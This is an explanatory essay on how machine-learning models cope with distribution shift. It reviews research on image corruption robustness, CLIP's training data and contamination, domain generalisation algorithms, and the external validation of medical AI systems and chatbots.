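The obvious way to prepare a model for noisy photographs is to train it on them. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures in 16 broad categories, using one kind of distortion for each copy. The copies were consistently better than people at classifying pictures with the distortion they were trained on. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

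Training a network on one image distortion hardly helped it with others. Performance improved slightly on a few and got worse on some. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Both look like static to a person, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on eight distortions, including one of the two kinds of noise. It did well on all eight but got only 11–14% of pictures with the other kind of noise right. Random guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

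Data augmentation adds altered copies of pictures to the training data, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. By 2021, several augmentation methods had greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C, the standard test of blur, noise and similar corruptions, even though their developers had left the test's own corruptions out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that the gains came from training alterations that resembled the test corruptions, rather than from a general ability to handle distortion. For example, laying shifted copies of a picture over one another produces an image that resembles motion blur. Models trained with geometric changes like this did much better on motion blur, while models trained with colour changes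 did not improve.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues calculated how each alteration changes a network's internal representation of a picture, averaged over many pictures. If f(a) is that average change for a training alteration a, and f(c) is the average for a test corruption c, then

distance = the smallest value of |f(a) − f(c)| among the sampled training alterations

Researchers trained networks on tiny photographs using each of the 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance between the training alterations and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

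The formula uses the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar examples were enough to keep error low. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels over a picture. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. This is encouraging for rare inputs, but noise is an easy case. It looks much the same on a dog as on a lorry, so a network can learn about it from pictures of anything.

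They then designed 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary network found both sets about equally hard:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

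Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square image patches, cut the error by 8.8 points on the old corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. DeepAugment with AugMix, which applies a much broader range of changes, kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions. A broad method is more likely to include a change that resembles an unforeseen corruption. The new corruptions were not simply harder, because five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error.

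Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) later found the same limit in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-50 further on pictures, half of which had semi-transparent coloured shapes laid over them. The network learned to cope with new kinds, sizes and rotations of shapes, but not with new colours.

### Why CLIP seemed to break the pattern

Networks trained on much larger collections appeared to avoid this problem. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with people on 17 sets of unusual images. Networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human robustness, and two beat people on an overall measure. None of them came close to people on heavily blurred pictures. Network design made little systematic difference.

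CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had plenty of effective robustness, unlike most of the models that Taori and colleagues had tested. Effective robustness means higher accuracy on shifted data than a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test, but CLIP lost about 6. It also did unusually well on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, and on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches.

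CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text to describe the categories at test time, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for giving matching items similar representations and mismatched items different ones.

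They ruled out dataset size by citing Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, who found that more data from the same source raises accuracy but not effective robustness.

#### Separating the captions from the pictures

To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures with this text, using CLIP's approach, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on ordinary test data, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

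The models trained on captions were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the raw text, so language might have helped a better model. Fang and colleagues therefore also gave the models the text component of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They then did the reverse, starting with data that does make CLIP robust, 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures, and removing most of the language. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same picture. After that, they used the captions only to assign labels. If a caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, they gave the picture that label. This produced 1.7 million labelled pictures, which they used for a second round of training.

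| Training on the same Flickr pictures | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures first, then simple labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so a model did not need to learn from full captions to gain it.

#### Wording and objective

The wording of the prompts used at test time did not explain CLIP's robustness either. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of these phrases. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing random guesses into the model's predictions had the same effect.

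The measure allows this because guesses are equally bad on every test. Take a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, which puts it exactly on the line from Recht and colleagues' results. If it replaces half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 categories, it will score about 40% and 34%. The line predicts only 24% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 40% on ImageNet, so the ruined model appears to have gained 10 points of effective robustness. (The real relation bends at low accuracy, so the exact figure is only illustrative.)

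Finally, several models trained on ImageNet with contrastive objectives showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kinds of pictures in the training set. Under this explanation, captions help indirectly, because they let developers gather varied pictures without labelling each one.

Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of the pictures matters. Varied photographs might teach a model more general features, or the web might contain so many sketches that ImageNet-Sketch is already familiar to CLIP.

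### Duplicates and domain contamination

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in the ImageNet-Sketch test set in LAION-400M, a public collection of web data often used to train versions of CLIP. ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. A model trained on LAION was right on up to 69% of the sketches that had copies in its training data, but on only 35% of those without a similar picture there.

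To measure how much this mattered, they removed far more than the copies. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was closer to the sketch, so the remaining pictures were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's are. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, and they trained CLIP again on the rest.

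Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so the closest matches accounted for only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP beat that score. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

Deleting the training images closest to the test images can leave many others in the same style. If the test includes a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes very similar sketches of dogs but can leave thousands of sketches of cats and bicycles. This is domain contamination, the same problem that weakened ImageNet-C as a test of unfamiliar distortions. Training on the remaining sketches helps a model learn to recognise line drawings, which improves its performance on every sketch in the test, while a duplicate can give it the answer to one test picture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues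 recognised this, but removing the remaining sketches would require a program that could tell drawings from photographs.

#### Building a domain classifier

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built that program in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging mainly by texture. A picture that kept fine surface detail counted as natural, even if it was a photograph with a watermark, and one with flat or simplified surfaces counted as a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm counted as ambiguous. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority view matched the original label for 93% of them.

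The team used 13,000 of the labelled pictures to train several classifiers, 3,000 to choose among them and set their thresholds, and 3,000 as a final test. All the classifiers started from an existing CLIP model. The team chose one to detect photographs and another to detect renditions, and set each threshold so that 98% of the pictures the classifier accepted from the threshold-setting group were correct. At these thresholds, the photograph detector found only 41% of the photographs and the rendition detector 35% of the renditions. The low yield was acceptable because LAION is so large. After removing duplicates, the team had about 200 million LAION pictures to sort, from which the detectors selected 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

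According to the classifiers, at least 6.4% of the earlier study's most heavily pruned training set, or more than 11 million pictures, still consisted of renditions. The strict figure for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%.

#### Training on photographs alone

The team then trained a small version of CLIP on different sets of 57 million pictures. They also used the classifiers to clean the tests, because test sets such as ImageNet-R contained some ordinary photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

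| Training pictures | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The clearest comparison is between the first and last rows. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings and paintings therefore came from training on such images.

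The photograph set probably contained some drawings or mixed pictures, since 95% of the pictures the detector accepted in the final test were photographs. If 2–5% of the 57 million pictures were not photographs, that would be one to three million, and a truly clean set might have produced a score below 17.8%. The models were also far smaller than the best versions of CLIP and were trained on far less data. But the proportional loss was similar for every training set from 4 million to 57 million pictures, with no sign of shrinking as the sets grew.

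Training on photographs helped the models recognize renditions such as drawings, but far less efficiently than training on renditions did. With more photographs in the training set, a model needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

On the photographic test sets ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, by contrast, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Drawings in the training data therefore can't explain why CLIP recognizes chairs at odd angles better than ImageNet models do. Web photographs may include more odd angles than ImageNet does, which would be a subtler form of contamination. The experiment can't show whether they do, because its classifiers sorted pictures by texture, not viewpoint.

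### How often a concept must appear

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) examined how many examples of a concept models need by comparing how often the concept appeared in training with how well models later handled it. A training pair counted only if both its picture and its text matched the concept. The CLIP-type models had trained on four collections of 3 million to 400 million picture-text pairs, and the 17 classification tests covered subjects from food and flowers to aircraft. The tests were "zero-shot", meaning that the models had not trained on the tests' own labelled examples.

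The relation they found is log-linear. If n is the number of training examples of a concept, then roughly

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

where a and b are constants for a given set of models and tests. Each tenfold increase in n adds the same number of points, b.

As an invented example, let a and b both be 10 points, and suppose a training set contains a million pictures of guitars and a thousand of hurdy-gurdies:

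| | Pictures now | Accuracy now | Pictures in a tenfold larger set | Accuracy then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 1,000,000 | 70% | 10,000,000 | 80% |
| Hurdy-gurdy | 1,000 | 40% | 10,000 | 50% |

Enlarging the whole dataset improves accuracy on both instruments, but the gap stays at 30 points because it depends only on the ratio between the two picture counts. The gap would begin to close only when accuracy on guitars approached 100%. Searching specifically for hurdy-gurdies would take much less effort, since nine thousand more pictures of them would bring the same 10-point gain as a tenfold increase in the whole dataset.

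This helps only if developers know what is missing. Few captions mention that a chair is on its side, so counting concepts this way would not reveal a shortage of overturned chairs. The concepts being compared also differ in more than frequency. A rare species of bird may be hard to recognise partly because it looks like common ones, and extra pictures might then help less than the formula predicts.

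### Algorithms for domain generalisation

A developer could try to learn more from existing pictures instead of collecting new ones. Domain generalisation algorithms take training data from several sources, or domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and look for features that work in all of them. Developers hope these features will also work in a domain the model has never seen, such as sketches.

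CORAL matches the average and spread of a network's internal features across domains. Invariant risk minimisation trains the network to produce features for which the same final decision rule is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the domains with the largest errors. Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation, ignores which domain each picture came from and minimises the average error over all the pictures.

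Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with eight domain generalization algorithms under identical conditions. They used seven datasets, held out one domain at a time for testing, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains. The best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst, Group DRO, averaged 65.5%.

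Their plain training also beat the previously published results they compared it with. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, image augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that other methods might improve with the same changes. Some earlier gains may therefore have come from comparing a new algorithm with a poorly tuned standard one.

Every algorithm has settings that someone must choose, and this choice mattered more than the choice of algorithm:

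| Pictures used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| One whole training domain at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Pictures from the hidden test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

The last row is not a fair test, because a developer who had labelled pictures from the new domain could train on them. But researchers who chose settings this way without reporting it could gain about two points, far more than CORAL's lead over plain training.

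The Colored MNIST dataset deliberately includes a shortcut. The colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, but the relation changes from one domain to another. With settings chosen on the test domain, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. With settings chosen on the training domains, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%, respectively. Invariant risk minimisation could avoid the shortcut, but nothing in the training domains showed which settings it needed to do so.

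Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the task is realistic, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a small set of them. This fits the results for CLIP, where adding renditions to the training set worked well, but labeling examples is less help with an event that nobody has photographed.

### Simulated and generated pictures

Developers can generate training images that they cannot collect. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate simple objects on a table for a robot arm, using only computer-rendered scenes. They randomised the textures, lighting and camera position so widely that the real table might look like another variation, and did not try to make the scenes realistic. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

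Randomisation works by widening the training distribution until it includes something close to the real scene. Mintun and colleagues' broad augmentation methods transferred better for much the same reason. But a simulator varies only what its developers thought to vary, such as the angle of a chair, and never shows an object that nobody modelled.

Image generators can change real photographs without a simulator. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features, since a model cannot rely on a feature that changes while the label stays the same. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, applied this idea to backgrounds. They used software to outline the object in each training picture, then generated four new backgrounds around it. They trained a network to represent the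 same object similarly against different backgrounds, and finished training with a version of Group DRO.

In the Waterbirds image dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Standard training reached 91.6% accuracy on average but only 70.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. The new method raised accuracy on the worst combination to 92.5%.

Most of that gain did not require generated pictures. Group DRO alone reached 91.6% accuracy on the worst combination. The table below compares its worst-group accuracy with that of the full method.

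| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO, no generated pictures | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds, full method | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The full method beat retraining the last layer by nearly 9 points on MetaShift, but the difference was negligible on the other two datasets. When Yadav and colleagues added the generated pictures but skipped the step that matched representations, the worst-group score on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%.

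Generation should be most useful where weighting fails completely. For example, if every cow in a dataset stands on grass, a generator can make a cow on sand. Waterbirds does not test this because its training set includes some birds on the "wrong" background. The method also requires someone to notice first that the background is the problem, and it was trained using labels for each picture's background.

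The generator also has gaps in its training data, so it may be least reliable on the rarest subjects. A developer who generated unusual scenes for training would need to check them, as Alzahrani and colleagues did with their altered animals and objects. If the checkers, whether people or programs, rejected whatever looked wrong, they could discard the strangest correct pictures, as happened when people voted on images for ImageNet.

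### Curated data against larger data

A carefully chosen training set can be at least as good as one that collects everything. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 released vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often a model misclassified a changed image after classifying the original correctly, averaged over six types of change, including colour shifts, geometric masks, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's artistic styles. They call this adversarial robustness, but the changes were clearly visible, and most were not designed to fool a particular model.

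The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not beat it. Many CLIP models also did worse than the size of their training data would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality can matter more than quantity.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because nobody trained the same model on both kinds of data. A tenfold larger training set was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, but larger models also tended to have larger training sets. After adjustment for model size, the effect of ten times more data shrank to about half a point, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times larger. The four versions of DINOv2 were all trained on the same 142 million images, and the larger ones were more robust. The winning version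 has over a billion parameters, so its size may explain much of its lead.

A controlled experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) supports the narrower claim that selecting training data can replace adding more of it. They kept only the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to six ImageNet-based tests. CLIP trained on these roughly matched a model trained on 200 million pictures, and it beat one trained on another 100 million that had been filtered only to remove duplicates. The discarded pictures had apparently contributed little to performance on those six tests.

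But the researchers chose the pictures for their resemblance to the tests, so the result does not show that the discarded ones were useless.

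## Medical AI outside the dataset it was built on

A hospital's X-rays are a curated dataset, even if nobody meant to curate them. They show only the patients who came to that hospital, and its own machines and doctors produced the images and labels. If another hospital installs a model trained on them, the patients, machines and doctors will be different.

Researchers test medical models in three main ways. Internal validation uses held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. It can reveal memorisation, but the test patients share any peculiarities of those hospitals. External validation uses patients from other hospitals, often by running the model on old records, so it can reveal reliance on something that the new hospitals do differently. In a field study, staff use the system on patients as they arrive. This can show whether nurses take usable pictures, whether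 doctors act on warnings and, if the study is large enough, whether patients end up healthier. Some prospective studies run the model on new patients as they arrive but measure only its accuracy.

Medical studies often report accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

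### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing.

| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
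|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues found that a model trained on combined data from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on a mixed group of patients from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's when they tested each group separately. The mixed score was higher partly because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's data. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Internal validation alone would therefore have made combining the data look far more helpful than it was.

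A rule that ignores the lungs can exploit this difference. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays, and NIH supplied about 80% of the others. If the rule gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one, then

AUC = (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test patients.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. A strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network perfectly separated X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8%) than on the wards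 (41.1%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's pictures had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Even a model that one hospital builds for its own use can therefore learn this kind of shortcut.

To test whether pneumonia models really used the hospital as a clue, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Pneumonia always affected 5% of the patients overall, but its split between the hospitals varied:

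| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the model did on test data from those same hospitals and the worse it did on data from Indiana. The model trained on data with equal disease rates across hospitals did almost as well in Indiana as it did internally.

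The underlying cause was that patients and labels differed between sites, and the networks could use details of the images to exploit this. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling program also used a looser standard than the other two sites, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

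Despite the shortcut, the combined model had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815, although there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the margin of error ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A hospital would still have found the model hard to use for screening, because at the setting that caught 38 of the 39 cases, it also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia.

### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

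Early in the pandemic, several teams trained models on COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and X-rays of healthy people or patients with other illnesses from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 other X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

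The researchers mapped the regions that most affected the networks' answers. The maps often highlighted the left-or-right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. This changed the model's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. For the patient without COVID-19, the predicted odds of having it rose about a millionfold. This result shows that a marker can dominate an answer, but it comes from a single pair of images and doesn't show how often that happens.

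DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the definition of COVID-19 explained the drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Simpler networks did no better. The best remaining explanation is the way developers had combined the images.

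Networks trained on the Valencia X-rays also did well on internal test data and badly on the other dataset, even though both groups of patients came from one region. The Valencia patients without COVID-19 all came from one hospital, while those with it came from several. The two groups were also X-rayed at different times, and imaging methods may have changed in between.

External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex in both datasets. If COVID-19 was more common among men in both, a model could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease, which is less than the half that remained when the models were tested on data from Valencia.

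Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. X-rays of this condition often show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a model may learn to detect the tube. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the model could do well at every hospital. But it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Testing the model on patients as they arrive would reveal this failure.

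### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. In Thailand, a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a result, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. A Google system was 90% accurate in the laboratory and could return a result in ten minutes.

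Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the system's use in 11 Thai clinics over eight months by watching nurses screen patients and interviewing them. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how lighting varied between clinics and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The system often declined to grade these photographs, and slow internet connections also caused problems.

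Declining to grade a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but under the study's original rules the patient then had to see an eye specialist. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the system rejects 200 patients' photographs at random. About 180 of those 200 patients are healthy. Even if the system grades the other 800 patients' photographs perfectly and refers only the 80 or so who have the disease, about 180 of the 280 people it sends to a specialist are healthy.

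Poor lighting produced the bad images, and the referral rule meant that each one led to a trip and missed work for the patient. Beede's team changed the rule so that specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before making a referral. This reduced unnecessary referrals without any change to the model.

Automated screening in Thailand could be highly accurate. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study funded by Google and a Bangkok hospital, 79.2% of the patients the system flagged had the disease, compared with 75.6% of those flagged by retina specialists. Of the patients the system cleared, 95.5% were free of the disease, compared with 92.4% for the specialists. The study concludes that the system performed about as well as specialists in community screening, but that a large programme still has to account for local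 conditions and workflow. Zech and colleagues cite eye disease models by Ting and colleagues that also did well across external hospital systems, with AUCs of 0.889 to 0.983.

### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a prediction model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn doctors about patients at risk. Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients in Michigan in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in this test the model had an AUC of 0.63, that it flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Earlier reports had put its accuracy higher.

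A rate of 12% means about eight flagged patients for each real case, but *Transforming sepsis management* lists about 109 alerts per real case for the same study. The figures probably differ because the model updates its score throughout a hospital stay, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many validations judge each patient by a single score, such as the highest of the stay. The number of alerts would be more informative to a nurse who has to respond to every one.

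The cause of the poor result is less clear than in the X-ray studies. No images were involved, and the workflow could not have affected a comparison of scores with diagnoses. Michigan's patients may have differed from those Epic used. The definition of sepsis probably mattered too, because no single test shows when sepsis begins. Researchers have to choose which findings count and what time to treat as the onset, so a warning that is early by one definition may be late by another.

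Michigan's result was one of several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports that the model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on another hospital's validation could have greatly underestimated or overestimated how well the model would work on its own patients.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but results varied a good deal between institutions, and most alerts were still false. A model with a high AUC can still give mostly false alarms if few patients develop sepsis, as in the earlier example of machine parts with missing bolts. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients and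 find ways to silence some alerts.

A different sepsis system, TREWS, lost some accuracy in new conditions but remained useful enough for hospitals to adopt. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that TREWS had an AUC of 0.97 in internal validation and 0.88 in a prospective study of about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. About 27% of TREWS warnings were correct, more than twice the share for Epic's first model in Michigan, although the comparison is rough because the hospitals and definitions differed.

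### Chatbots with real users

Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, where each question contains the findings needed to answer it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people who consult a chatbot about symptoms. They worked with doctors to prepare ten medical scenarios for the study. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use other methods, such as an internet search.

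The chatbots alone identified the conditions in the medical scenarios with 95% accuracy, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. But Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that people who used the same chatbots made no better decisions than those who used other methods. The models and medical cases were the same in both tests, so the drop in performance must have come from the conversations between people and chatbots.

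Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return (Nature Asia, 2026). This is partly a distribution shift. A worried person's two-line message about a headache differs from a doctor's full description of the same case, and it may leave out the one symptom that makes the case an emergency. Bean and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated users failed to predict these problems, so testing a chatbot on users simulated by a language model is a poor substitute for a trial with real people.

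The study's summary advises people to rely on online searches or their own judgement, which goes further than finding chatbots "no better". Equal performance with internet search is no reason to prefer a chatbot, but it doesn't show that chatbots do harm. The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone who is actually ill may describe their symptoms more fully or less calmly. The chatbots are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one that asks better follow-up questions might recover some of the missing information, though higher exam scores alone would not show that it does.

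### Patient records and simulated cases

Only 5% of evaluations of medical language models used real patient data, according to a review cited in Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more*.

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 was an exception. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), they graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, so it had very little information early on. The model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, as Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports. M3 Global Research counted 76 patients, so the difference is about nine people.

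These records were as untidy as hospital records usually are, so the result is more relevant to clinics than an exam score. But staff had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down, so the model did not face the problem that Bean's participants could not overcome. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests using such models for second opinions until prospective studies are available.

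Early in a case, a doctor's main task is to list the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Another study from April 2026, by Rao and colleagues, found that language models were worse at making this list than at naming the final diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). A test that supplies all the findings and grades only the final answer would miss this weakness.

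Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* requires the model to gather its own information. The study converts 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and asks for further details, which a separate "gatekeeper" model reveals only in response to specific requests. The study also adds up the cost of visits and tests, so ordering everything is a poor strategy. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next test.

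The study came out in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, but in practice many of the journal cases would go to specialists, so the comparison doesn't show that the system is more accurate than the doctors who would normally handle them.

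The results are good evidence that the system can choose useful questions and tests when it gets reliable answers. The gatekeeper works from a written case, while a real patient might forget when the pain started or leave out a medicine. Bean and colleagues' finding about simulated users gives reason to expect the system to be somewhat less accurate with real ones.

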